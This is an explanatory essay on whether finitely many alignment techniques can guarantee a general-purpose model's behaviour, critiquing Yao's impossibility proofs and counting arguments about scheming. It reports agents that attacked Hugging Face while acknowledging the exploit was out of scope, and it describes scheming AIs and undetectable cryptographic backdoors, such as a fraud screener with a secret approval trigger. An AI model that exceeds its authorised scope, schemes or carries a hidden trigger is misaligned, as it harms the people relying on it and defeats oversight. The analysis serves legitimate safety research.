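# Can a finite set of alignment techniques cover everything a general-purpose model might do?

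## What would it mean for a finite set of techniques to cover all of a model's behaviour?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. It is hardest to state and to solve for general-purpose models, meaning the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which take in and produce text and have no single task. Developers have many methods for aligning these models and checking the result. A developer can apply only finitely many of them, but there is no obvious limit to the situations a general-purpose model may meet. In the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to have proved that no finite set of techniques can be enough. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "enough" means, and people who disagree about the answer often have different questions in mind.

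### Behaviour as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Researchers call the mapping from inputs to outputs, or to probabilities of outputs, a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, the input at each step, called the state, is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the output, called the action, is the next token.

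An agent is a language model that repeats this process with tools, such as a search engine or a command line. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's activity as a sequence that starts with a task prompt, then alternates between the model's outputs and the environment's replies until the agent stops. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next output. The probability of one complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. The probability of a whole course of action also depends on the environment's replies, which the developer does not control. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the policy as a map from the entire history of the interaction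 to probabilities of actions. That history includes any notes that the agent keeps and the software later loads back.

The input space is the set of all inputs a model can receive, which for an agent includes documents, tool results and earlier turns. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a case, taken from an investigation by the testing organisation METR, in which agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, and it carried on. It was responding partly to the conduct of other agents, which no user had typed in. Someone who looked at one command at a time could easily have missed what was wrong with the sequence.

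Yao's policies give one fixed output for each input, whereas a language model gives probabilities, and its standard final step gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite text, however harmful, therefore has some tiny chance of appearing unless the surrounding software cuts off unlikely tokens or blocks the result. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) concerns this kind of situation. The "support" is the set of outputs with non-zero probability, and training that preserves it can make a bad output rarer but cannot rule it out. The definition of "acceptable on this input" must therefore be either that the complete system cannot emit a bad output or that the chance of it doing so is below a stated bound.

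### Techniques and batteries

From here on, "technique" means any procedure that changes a model's behaviour or gives evidence about it. There are three kinds.

- **Training** changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that fix its policy. In Constitutional AI, for example, developers use written principles to generate the feedback from which the model learns.
- **Evaluation** gathers evidence about what the model does or can do. Google DeepMind's dangerous capability evaluations, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe, set the model tasks that stand in for a harmful ability and compare its score with a threshold.
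- **Steering** changes behaviour at run time without retraining, by instructions, by altering the model's internal activations or by filtering. Constitutional Classifiers++, a 2026 system that Großmann lists among modern guardrails, is a defence of the filtering type against prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

A battery is a fixed, finite list of techniques chosen before the model is deployed. Shah and colleagues' plan against deliberate misuse comes close to one. It includes safety training, capability evaluations, usage monitoring, access restrictions, and red teaming, in which people attack the protected system to find its gaps. It is not quite a battery because they expect to revise it as models improve and do not require it to withstand arbitrarily capable systems.

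The number of techniques in a battery means very little, because the same procedure can be counted as one technique or as many. Write A(π) for the policy that results when a developer applies technique A to policy π. Applying A₁, then A₂, then A₃ gives A₃(A₂(A₁(π))). The whole sequence takes a policy and returns a policy, so it is itself a technique. The same is true of evaluation when the result determines what the developer does next, such as adding a filter if the score exceeds a threshold and releasing the model otherwise. A battery of fifty techniques can therefore be counted as one. Conversely, a developer who trains on twenty written principles could call that twenty techniques.

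A finite method can cover infinitely many cases. One way to sort a list is to take its items one at a time and put each in its place among those already taken. After one item, the part already taken is trivially in order. If that part is in order before a step, it stays in order afterwards, because the next item goes between the smaller ones and the larger ones. The whole list is therefore in order after the last step, however long it is. These two observations show that the method works on infinitely many lists, so nobody has to test any of them.

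*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar technique for AI systems, a mask on the model's output. The mask uses a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The software runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and if the judge returns "false", the software instead sends a fixed reply that the judge is known to accept. This one technique covers the whole input space, because every output that leaves the system satisfies the judge, whatever the model computes.

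The guarantee holds only if the model always finishes its computation and the judge is right. Melo and colleagues name the second condition as the main practical difficulty. The judge also checks outputs one at a time, so when the model runs in a loop as an agent, a guarantee about each output doesn't extend to the whole course of action. Großmann cites work in which individually safe responses combine to reveal harmful information. Sorting is easy to prove correct because "in order" has an exact one-line definition, but nobody has such a definition of acceptable behaviour for a general-purpose assistant. The lack of a definition is an obstacle, though it is not caused by the list of techniques being finite.

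### Three standards of coverage

A question about coverage only makes sense once someone has settled which behaviour counts as acceptable for each input. That standard has to include usefulness, because a model that refuses every request would pass almost any standard based only on harm, and coverage would be trivial to achieve. Großmann would object that there is no fixed target to cover, since human values differ between people, conflict, change over time, and may change because of the AI systems themselves. This objection is serious, but it concerns what to aim at, not whether a finite set of techniques can cover it.

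The most demanding standard is universal coverage, which requires acceptable behaviour, or a correct verdict on that behaviour, for every possible input. Yao uses a function H that gives each output a degree of harm, and calls a policy π perfectly safe if H(π(x)) = 0 for every input x. A policy fails this standard if even one input leads to a harmful output, including an input that nobody will ever send.

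Probabilistic coverage means that a model behaves acceptably on all but a stated small share of the inputs it meets in deployment. Yao defines a quantity of this sort, the alignment error, as the measure of the set of inputs on which the model does harm, but does not specify which measure to use. The choice matters a lot because most possible token sequences are gibberish. A model's failure rate over all possible inputs is therefore a poor guide to its failure rate over the inputs people send, and vice versa.

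Even a small share of errors can mean many errors. Yao calculates that a system that makes a thousand decisions a second and errs once in a billion will err about every 11.6 days, or some 31 times a year. These errors need not be catastrophic failures, though Yao calls them that, because the preprint defines an error as any harm above zero and a catastrophe as harm above a critical threshold. The share of decisions that go wrong does not show how severe the errors are. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the related point that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. The share also holds only for a particular mix of inputs, and that mix changes if attackers start looking for failures.

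Some purposes call for a third standard, under which one named harm must never occur on any input, but the model's other behaviour need not be covered. Großmann's example of a narrow target is an agent restricted to approved actions. If the software around an agent provides no way to transfer money, the agent cannot transfer money through that software, whatever input it receives or text the model produces. This works because the harm is defined as an action. To guarantee instead that the agent never causes anyone to lose money, a developer would need to predict how the world responds to everything the agent does.

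A policy that meets the universal standard also meets the other two, but neither of those implies the other. An agent that can never transfer money may still often give bad medical advice, and if a system errs on only one in a billion inputs, that error may be a ruinous transfer.

### Achieving good behaviour and certifying it

Achieving universal coverage is different from certifying it. A training run might produce a model that behaves acceptably on every input even though nobody has any way to demonstrate this. Großmann makes the same distinction between constructing an aligned system and certifying one, and thinks both are generally infeasible in open-ended use, but allows that restricted cases may be solvable.

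Melo and colleagues argue that no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary AI system's outputs will satisfy a given judge. They also argue that engineers can build systems that provably satisfy the judge, by starting from a finite set of components proven to satisfy it and combining them only in ways that preserve that property. Both claims can hold because the engineers choose which system to build, while a general checker must work for any system it is given.

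Requiring a result to hold for every possible model is a separate demand from achieving coverage or certifying it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, defines a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that decides, for an arbitrary program, whether its behaviour has the required property. The paper's main theorems rule out such a verifier, but Gumbau Mezquita says explicitly that they leave open the verification of one fixed, finite system at one moment. A developer about to release a model has only one system to verify until the next update.

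Certification short of proof usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes to combine an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment with tests of behaviour and studies of the model's internals. The hope is that independent arguments may together make a decent case even if each has flaws, though the paper does not consider a strong argument of this kind possible with current techniques. The benefit of combining arguments depends heavily on their independence. Suppose any one of three arguments would suffice if sound, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. The chance that all three are unsound is 0.1% if their flaws are independent, but it can be as high as 10% if they all rely on the same assumption and it could be wrong.

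### The order of "every" and "some"

Suppose that a battery fails on a model if, once the developers have applied it, the model still misbehaves on some input or they have wrongly passed it as safe. Three claims about failure sound much alike:

- For every battery, some possible model defeats it.
- Some model defeats every battery.
- This battery fails on this model.

A toy example shows the difference between them. A model accepts only three inputs, A, B and C. An auditor has time to test two of them and passes the model if both answers are acceptable. The auditor can choose the two inputs in three ways, and there are three possible models that misbehave on exactly one input.

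| Battery | Model bad only on A | Model bad only on B | Model bad only on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests A and B | caught | caught | missed |
| Tests A and C | caught | missed | caught |
| Tests B and C | missed | caught | caught |

Every row of the table contains a "missed", so for every battery there is some possible model that it misses. But no model gets past every battery, because each of the three is missed by one pair of tests and caught by the other two pairs. The battery therefore works in six of the nine pairings. For example, an auditor who tests A and B will catch the model that is bad on A. The table leaves out the model with no bad input, on which no battery fails.

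The claim that every battery has some model that defeats it implies neither of the stronger claims without an extra premise. One model can defeat every battery only if all the batteries miss the same input, such as a fourth input that none of them can reach. A given battery fails on the developer's actual model only if that model's fault is on an input the battery doesn't test. This could happen by chance, since a single fault placed at random in the table escapes a given battery one time in three. It could happen far more reliably if an attacker or the training process favoured faults that the tests miss.

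Proofs that every set of techniques fails on some model often construct that model for the purpose. Melo and colleagues illustrate theirs with a program that contains the checker's code, runs the checker on the program itself, and then does the opposite of the verdict. Such a program exists for any proposed checker, so no checker is right about all programs, but this does not show that training would produce such a program. Yao's answer is that highly capable systems with objectives at odds with human values will seek out edge cases themselves. That is a prediction about trained models, and it needs evidence about them.

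## How many behaviours are there, and what does counting them show?

A developer could reasonably ignore the policies that defeat a battery if they were rare. Counting arguments are meant to show that these policies are the norm. They go from the number of possible inputs or policies to a conclusion about how likely, or how testable, good behaviour is. The numbers are enormous and mostly undisputed, but people disagree a good deal about what follows from them.

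### The size of the input space and the policy space

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^5000 different prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text. Each position can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so the total is 100,000^1,000. According to Yao, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, and about 10^61 Planck times (a tiny natural unit of time in physics) have passed since the Big Bang. If every atom had tested one prompt in every Planck time, they would have tested about 10^141 prompts by now, or one in every 10^4859.

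The number of policies grows even faster. Suppose an input consists of m bits and the output is a single yes or no. Then there are 2^m possible inputs. A policy assigns one of two outputs to each input, so there are 2^(2^m) possible policies.

| Input bits (m) | Inputs (2^m) | Yes/no policies (2^(2^m)) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 7 | 128 | about 3 × 10^38 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 2 × 10^308 |

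In a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan compares language models with chess. A chessboard has 64 squares, and he puts the number of legal possibilities at 10^40 and the number of all possibilities at between 10^111 and 10^123. Users can give a language model any input they can think up. Arvan concludes that the number of functions a model could learn is infinite for practical purposes, and that tests will only ever sample a tiny part of the situations it could encounter.

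Arvan is right that exhaustive testing is infeasible, although people can still know something about every case, as they can with sorting. He also argues that the same test results always fit both good and bad policies. That argument requires only one untested input, so it doesn't depend on the numbers being large.

The count also includes many policies that no actual model could carry out. Arvan puts ChatGPT at around 1.75 trillion parameters. If each takes up 16 bits, there are at most 2^(2.8 × 10^13) possible settings, so the model can carry out at most that many policies. There are 2^(10^5000) yes/no policies on prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a model of that size can carry out only a tiny fraction of them.

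### A case with eight inputs

With three input bits, the argument is small enough to follow by hand. Three bits give eight inputs, from 000 to 111, and 256 policies. If the output 0 is acceptable and 1 is harmful, the only safe policy always answers 0. A tester tries the six inputs from 000 to 101 and gets 0 each time.

Each clean test rules out half of the remaining policies, so after six tests, four of the 256 are left. One is safe, one does harm only on 110, one only on 111, and one on both. If all 256 policies were equally likely at the start, the chance that the model is safe has risen from 1 in 256 to 1 in 4, but only because there are fewer inputs left on which it could fail. The chance of harm on 111 is still one half, since two of the four remaining policies do harm there. The six clean results give no information about the two untested inputs. Under the same assumption, after 1,000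 clean tests on 1,024 inputs, each of the other 24 still has an even chance of leading to harm.

This discouraging result comes entirely from the assumption that all policies are equally likely. Suppose instead that training has a 25% chance of producing the always-0 policy, a 25% chance of producing the always-1 policy, and a 50% chance split equally among the other 254. The same six clean tests leave the same four policies, three of them unsafe, but the chance that the model is safe is now about 98%. If the always-0 policy swaps probabilities with the policy that does harm only on 111, the chance of safety after the same tests is below 1%. A developer therefore can't judge how much to trust a clean set of tests from the number of surviving policies without knowing how likely training was to produce each one.

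### Yao's single safe policy

Yao uses this kind of count to prove that perfectly safe policies can make up as little as 2^(−2^m) of all policies. This is 1 in 65,536 for m = 4 and about 10^−308 for m = 10. Yao counts the yes/no policies, assumes that exactly one is safe, such as the one that always outputs 0, and divides one by the total.

Yao's proof introduces m as a number of inputs, which is a mistake because m inputs allow only 2^m yes/no policies. The figure 2^(2^m) is correct for m input bits. With ten inputs the safe share is 1 in 1,024, while with ten input bits it is about 10^−308. Yao probably meant bits, since one of the preprint's charts labels the horizontal axis in bits, and the arithmetic works on that reading.

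The assumption of a single safe policy matters more. Most requests to an assistant have many acceptable answers, if only because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If 99% of the possible outputs are acceptable on each of 1,024 inputs, the share of policies that are safe on all of them is 0.99^1,024, or about 3 in 100,000. That is small, but some 300 orders of magnitude larger than Yao's figure for the same number of inputs. If 99.9% of outputs are acceptable, the share is about 36%. The 99% and 99.9% are only illustrative, and the true percentage depends on what counts as acceptable, for example whether harmless gibberish does.

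Yao could fairly reply that safe policies become rare again as the number of inputs grows. With 20 input bits there are about a million inputs, and even if 99% of outputs are acceptable on each, the safe share of all policies is roughly 10^−4577. Under universal coverage, then, safe policies remain rare even when more outputs count as acceptable, unless every output is acceptable on nearly every input.

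But a share of all policies can be read as a probability only once we specify how a developer chooses a policy. Yao's share is the chance of getting a safe policy if every policy is equally likely to be chosen, and no developer chooses that way.

### The claim that safe networks have zero volume

Another of Yao's scarcity theorems concerns the weights of ReLU networks, a common kind whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space, and Lebesgue measure extends the idea of length, area and volume to such spaces. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area, and a point picked at random on the sheet will almost surely miss it. According to the theorem, the robustly safe networks likewise have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one.

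In the proof, each network has a safety margin and counts as robustly safe if that margin is at least some positive number ε. The margin is assumed to be continuous, so a small enough change in the weights changes it only slightly. The proof's next step is the claim that an arbitrarily small change can always push a safe network out of the safe set. That can be true of a network whose margin is exactly ε, but not of one whose margin is 3ε. By continuity, every network close enough to the second one has a margin above 2ε and is also safe, and these networks fill a small ball with positive volume. A large enough change may well make that network unsafe, but the proof requires the change to be arbitrarily small.

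A model with a single weight w shows the same thing. It multiplies its input, a number between 0 and 1, by w, and does harm if the result is greater than 1. Every w up to 1 is safe on all infinitely many inputs. The weight 0.5 has safe neighbours on both sides, and the safe set is half the number line.

Another gap is in the proof's use of Lebesgue's density theorem, which concerns the share of each small ball that is unsafe. Finding one unsafe point in every ball isn't enough, because removing single points from a disc leaves its area unchanged.

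Yao also has a general result meant to extend such theorems from perfect safety to small error tolerances. Its proof treats the networks within a looser tolerance as a subset of those within a stricter one, which is backwards. Every network that errs at most once in a billion cases also errs at most once in a million, but the reverse isn't true. The set of networks that meet a strict standard could therefore have zero volume while the set that meet a slightly looser one has a substantial volume.

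Other parts of the preprint depend on the zero-volume claim, including the theorem that training will almost never reach a safe network. Training traces a path through the space of weights, and Yao argues that a generic path misses a set this thin. That would not follow even if the safe set had zero volume. A flat surface with no thickness has zero volume, but a path through a room can easily cross it. For a generic path to miss the safe set, the set would have to be at least two dimensions smaller than the whole space, which the earlier theorem does not show.

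Yao's own simulation does not fit the claim either. It drew 50,000 linear policies, which are much simpler than deep networks, and estimated each one's probability of a hazard. For 186 of them (0.372%), the estimate was below the threshold of 0.01. The preprint presents this as empirical support for the measure-zero results, but if the set of policies under the threshold had zero volume, the expected number of such policies in the sample would have been zero. Low-hazard policies are uncommon among random linear ones, at about 1 in 269, but someone could find one by drawing a few hundred at random, without any training. A hazard probability of 1% is far too high for many uses, and the simulation doesn't show how quickly the share falls under stricter thresholds.

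### Training is not a random draw of policies

The usual reply to counting arguments is that training does not pick policies at random. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) develops this reply against an argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. The argument is that many different goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training for the sake of something else later, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. The conclusion is that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer, because there are "more" of them.

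Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of the counting argument. Networks that overfit, meaning they fit their training examples but fail on new ones, can do almost anything on the new ones, while networks that generalise have to get them right. There are therefore vastly more possible networks that overfit, so by the same reasoning training should produce a network that overfits.

Belrose and Pope use the example of a network that other researchers trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these assignments get all 992 training problems right, and the share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen. According to Belrose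 and Pope, wider networks also usually generalise better, whereas the count would suggest that larger networks generalise worse because they can represent more functions.

Bad networks are possible, even though the prediction failed. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a small batch of examples. This procedure found a network that got 98.5% of the new examples right, even though many of the bad networks lay close to it in the space of weights.

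Belrose and Pope trace the problem to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. One puzzle they cite involves a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If all side lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have sides under 50 centimetres. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth of them do, because a 50-centimetre cube has an eighth of the largest volume. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens counting arguments about AI to a creationist argument that counts the possible sequences of a protein, notes how few of them work, and concludes that nature could not have found one at random. The count may be right, but natural selection does not pick sequences at random.

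The most interesting reply to Belrose and Pope accepts that policies should not be weighted equally and proposes a better count. Many different settings of a network's weights carry out the same policy, and simpler policies tend to have more settings. Suppose a program is 100 bits long. If a policy requires only 20 of the bits to have particular values, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs carry it out. A more complicated policy that fixes 60 bits has only 2^40 programs, about a trillion times fewer. Counting programs therefore favours simple policies, which is compatible with networks that generalise. Defenders of this version of the argument say that most goals that fit the training data would still be bad after this weighting. A sceptic in the same discussion objected that the conclusion then depends entirely on the simplicity weighting, not on the counting. For example, 600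 heads in a thousand tosses are good evidence that a coin's bias is near 60%, however many other values one could list.

Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version of the argument, in which there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that the same could once have been said about overfitting. This is a fair point, but testing a model on fresh examples reveals overfitting, whereas a competent schemer would do well on them too, so success there doesn't count against scheming in the same way. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of one argument for scheming can't justify a number that low. They would have to justify it with their positive claims about what training favours, which they give only briefly.

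### The preference of networks for simple functions

Researchers can test whether networks favour simple policies, at least on a small scale. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using the kind of yes/no policies described above with seven input bits. That gives 128 inputs and about 3 × 10^38 policies, all of which their network was large enough to represent.

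They first set the network's weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded the policy it expressed each time. To measure a policy's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and estimated how far the string could be compressed. A policy that always answers 0 compresses to almost nothing, while a patternless one hardly compresses. The number of policies with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a policy picked uniformly at random would almost certainly be complex. But the probability that the network expressed a particular policy fell roughly as 2^(−K). These two effects cancel, so the network was about as likely to produce a policy at one level of complexity as at another. For example, there are about a million policies at complexity 20, each about a millionth as likely as the simplest, and about a billion at complexity 30, each about a billionth as likely.

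Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 policies fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picked one of these uniformly at random did no better than guessing on the other half, as in the eight-input case. The trained networks did much better when the target policy was simple.

This alone would not show that the preference for simplicity was the cause, so Mingard and colleagues varied it. In one type of network, a wider spread of initial weights weakens the preference. These networks still fitted the training half perfectly but did much worse on the other half when the target was simple. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest policies were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average policy, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of complex policies.

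The experiments also qualify the usual reply that counting tells us nothing about training. Training behaves, to a first approximation, like a random draw from the weight settings that fit the training data, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues reported in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of the same work. A count of weight settings therefore predicts the outcome fairly well, unlike a count of policies, which is what Yao's scarcity theorem uses. The one safe policy in the theorem's example outputs 0 on every input. This is about as simple as a policy can be, so random weights would produce it far more often than the theorem's equal shares suggest.

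How much this helps with a real assistant depends on whether acceptable behaviour is simple. When the target policy was very complex, the networks with the strong preference for simplicity also did badly. Elsewhere in the preprint, Yao argues that real-world safety consists of a huge number of arbitrary rules, such as statutes and taboos, that cannot be compressed and would not fit into any feasible network. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem whose safe policy always outputs 0, but it is the more plausible description of acceptable behaviour. Yao doesn't estimate how much information the rules contain or how much a network can hold, so the claim that they won't fit is a conjecture. The results for 128 inputs also don't establish how a language model treats its 10^5000 prompts. They measure average error on untested inputs, and a network with a low average can still fail badly on a few.

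A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong policy. One participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right whether the coin was there or not. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin. Training did not produce any of the countless stranger policies that would have fitted those episodes equally well. But the researchers could make this fix only because someone had noticed that "go right" and "get the coin" could lead to different behaviour.

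## Has anyone proved that no finite set of techniques is enough?

Yao also has a theorem about alignment techniques that does not rely on safe policies being rare. In the first version of *The Alignment Trap*, Yao claimed that no finite set of techniques can give universal coverage. The second version claims that for any countable set of techniques, there is a policy that none of them aligns. A set is countable if all its members can be put on one numbered list, even an endless one. Every finite set is countable, so the newer claim would imply the older one.

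Any technique a computer can carry out is a program, which is a finite string of characters. All such strings fit on one numbered list, shortest first, so the set of all programmable techniques is countable. If Yao is right, a single policy therefore defeats every technique anyone could ever program, including those nobody has thought of yet.

The preprint has one author, Yao, and does not seem to have appeared in a journal. According to the preprint, the core theorems are still being formally verified in Lean 4, software that checks every step of a proof. But the proof of this theorem is short enough to check by hand.

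### How a diagonal argument works

The proof is a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor made famous in 1891 by using it to show that some infinite sets are not countable. Suppose someone claims to have a numbered list of all the yes/no policies that take a whole number as input. We can construct a policy that is missing from the list. On input 1, it gives the opposite of the first policy's answer. On input 2, it gives the opposite of the second policy's answer, and so on. The new policy can't be the first one on the list, because they disagree on input 1, and it can't be the 500th, because they disagree on input 500. In a table with a row for each policy and a column for each input, the reversed answers lie on the diagonal.

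This works because every policy on the list stays the same while we construct the new one. Alignment techniques complicate this because their purpose is to change the policy they are applied to.

### The gap in Yao's proof

Yao numbers the techniques A₁, A₂ and so on, and divides the input space into slices, one for each technique. An input is a pair (i, y), where i is the slice number and y is some data. The output 0 is safe and 1 is unsafe. Yao takes a policy known to be safe, such as one that always gives the same harmless reply, and constructs a new policy, π*. On slice i, π* simulates the policy that Aᵢ would produce from the safe policy, and gives the opposite output.

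Yao concludes that π* is still unsafe on slice i after a developer applies Aᵢ to it. This doesn't follow. The construction determines what π* does before treatment, by comparison with what Aᵢ does to a different policy. It doesn't constrain what Aᵢ does to π*.

An example with three techniques shows the problem. The safe policy always outputs 0.

| Technique | Treated safe policy, on the technique's own slice | π* on that slice | Treated π*, on slices 1, 2 and 3 |
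|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ leaves the model unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A₂ replaces the model with one that always refuses | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A₃ reverses every output | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Yao's conclusion requires the treated π* to output 1 on slice 1 after A₁, on slice 2 after A₂ and on slice 3 after A₃. It does so after A₁ and A₃, but after A₂ it outputs 0 everywhere.

A₂ alone disproves the theorem. It turns every policy into a safe one, including any that Yao could construct, so no policy defeats a set of techniques that contains A₂. This counterexample fits Yao's own definitions, since the preprint treats a policy that always outputs 0 as perfectly safe. If no perfectly safe policy existed, the theorem would be true, but only because no technique could produce one, and the diagonal construction would be unnecessary. The theorem as stated could not be proved in Lean either, unless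 Yao added the missing step as an assumption.

Yao justifies the missing step by claiming that the definition of π* creates a "self-referential loop" that no computable technique can resolve. There is no loop, because π* depends only on the techniques and the safe policy. One could add a real loop with Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory that lets a program use a copy of its own code. π* could then simulate applying Aᵢ to itself and do the opposite of what the treated version would do. But if the treated version is safe on slice i, then π* is unsafe there before treatment, which only means that Aᵢ has repaired it.

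The same diagonal argument does work against a checker, as in Melo and colleagues' proof, because the program acts after the checker's verdict and can always make it wrong. But when a developer trains or steers a model, the technique acts last, and the developer deploys the result. The argument therefore doesn't carry over from techniques that only judge a model to techniques that change it.

Yao's construction does prove that π* differs from every policy the listed techniques can make from the safe one, so the techniques can't turn one starting model into every possible policy. This is no cause for concern, because a developer wants to reach a good policy, not every policy. Wherever a technique keeps the safe policy safe, π* is harmful, so no one would want to reach it.

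### A policy for every audit

Yao's companion theorem about testing is valid. For any finite suite of tests, some policy passes all of them and causes a catastrophe on an input outside the suite. Suppose the suite has a million prompts. Far more prompts are possible, so we can pick one that the suite leaves out. A policy that behaves safely on every prompt except that one will pass every test. The proof requires only that there are more possible inputs than tests, that the tests are black-box, and that the model can distinguish the chosen prompt from the tested ones.

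This proof shows that a fixed list of black-box tests cannot certify universal coverage for every possible model. But as with other proofs that construct a bad model, a developer can learn very little from it about any particular trained model. The theorem holds whether the developer's model is perfectly safe or has a thousand hidden faults, so it can't help the developer find out which. The same argument applies to ordinary software. For any finite set of test lists, there is a program that sorts all of them correctly and scrambles some other list, but that is no reason to distrust a sorting program that has been proved correct.

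The theorem also doesn't cover inspecting the model's internals or changing the model. If the bad policy were a short program, someone who read the code would notice the line that singles out one prompt. A neural network's weights are much harder to read, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are. A developer who adds an output filter may prevent the catastrophe without learning which prompt would have caused it.

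### What a valid impossibility proof would need

Nobody wants a model that always refuses, and Yao presumably didn't mean to count one as a success. One of Yao's suggestions is to limit what AI systems can do until verification becomes feasible, which makes sense only if the barriers concern capable systems. An obvious fix is to require that techniques keep the model useful.

That requirement alone doesn't restore the theorem. If a judge can recognise every harmful output, Melo and colleagues' mask works on every model that always finishes its computation, and it removes only harmful outputs. If the model also had to stay useful on requests for which every useful answer is harmful, no policy could meet the standard, regardless of the number of techniques.

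A repaired theorem must therefore also assume that harm is difficult to recognise. This assumption is realistic, since a program with a subtle security flaw can look much like a sound one, and approving a tax return looks the same whether or not the return is honest.

Yao does have a theorem with a requirement of this kind, for techniques that preserve capability. It measures capability by circuit size, roughly the number of elementary operations needed to compute the policy, and requires that a technique leave this size almost unchanged. But a policy can have a large circuit without being useful. For example, a policy that only ever chooses between two polite refusals, by some very complicated rule, could be as large as the original model. A technique that replaced every model with a policy like this, of matching size, would make them all safe and still meet Yao's definition of preserving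 capability.

Limits on how efficient alignment can be are easier to defend. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (AAAI proceedings), Nayebi considers N agents, some of them human, who must reach approximate agreement on M objectives with high probability. Nayebi proves that once N or M is large enough, alignment has an overhead that no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid. A developer who wants to satisfy many people on many objectives should therefore expect a large overhead, but the result doesn't show that a finite list of techniques will fail.

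### Triggers hidden by cryptography

A backdoor, or hidden trigger, is a condition on the input that makes an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave. Yao argues that for any technique that preserves capability, some model has a trigger that survives it, and that checking the treated model is as hard as breaking a code. The trigger depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. Yao reasons that a technique can't remove the harmful behaviour without identifying the inputs that cause it, and can't identify those inputs without the key.

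The construction has a basic flaw because Yao's model misbehaves on about half of all inputs. A tester who can recognise the misbehaviour would need only a few tries to find it, and the chance of missing it in 20 random tries is about one in a million. Yao also measures the difficulty of verification by the size of the smallest circuit that correctly determines whether one given policy is safe. A single policy is either safe or unsafe, so either a tiny circuit that always outputs "safe" or one that always outputs "unsafe" would qualify, even if nobody knew which.

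A rarer trigger would be harder to detect, and it might even be undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that in some cases an attacker can plant a backdoor that no defender can detect without breaking standard cryptography. It gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but its developer has built it so that a tiny change to any return, such as writing the address differently, makes the model approve it. Only the developer knows which change to make, and could sell that knowledge to tax evaders.

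Yao's argument wrongly infers that what cannot be identified cannot be removed. Goldwasser and colleagues compare removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n, meaning that it returns the remainder after dividing the sum by n. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and nobody knows which. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results, which cancels out u.

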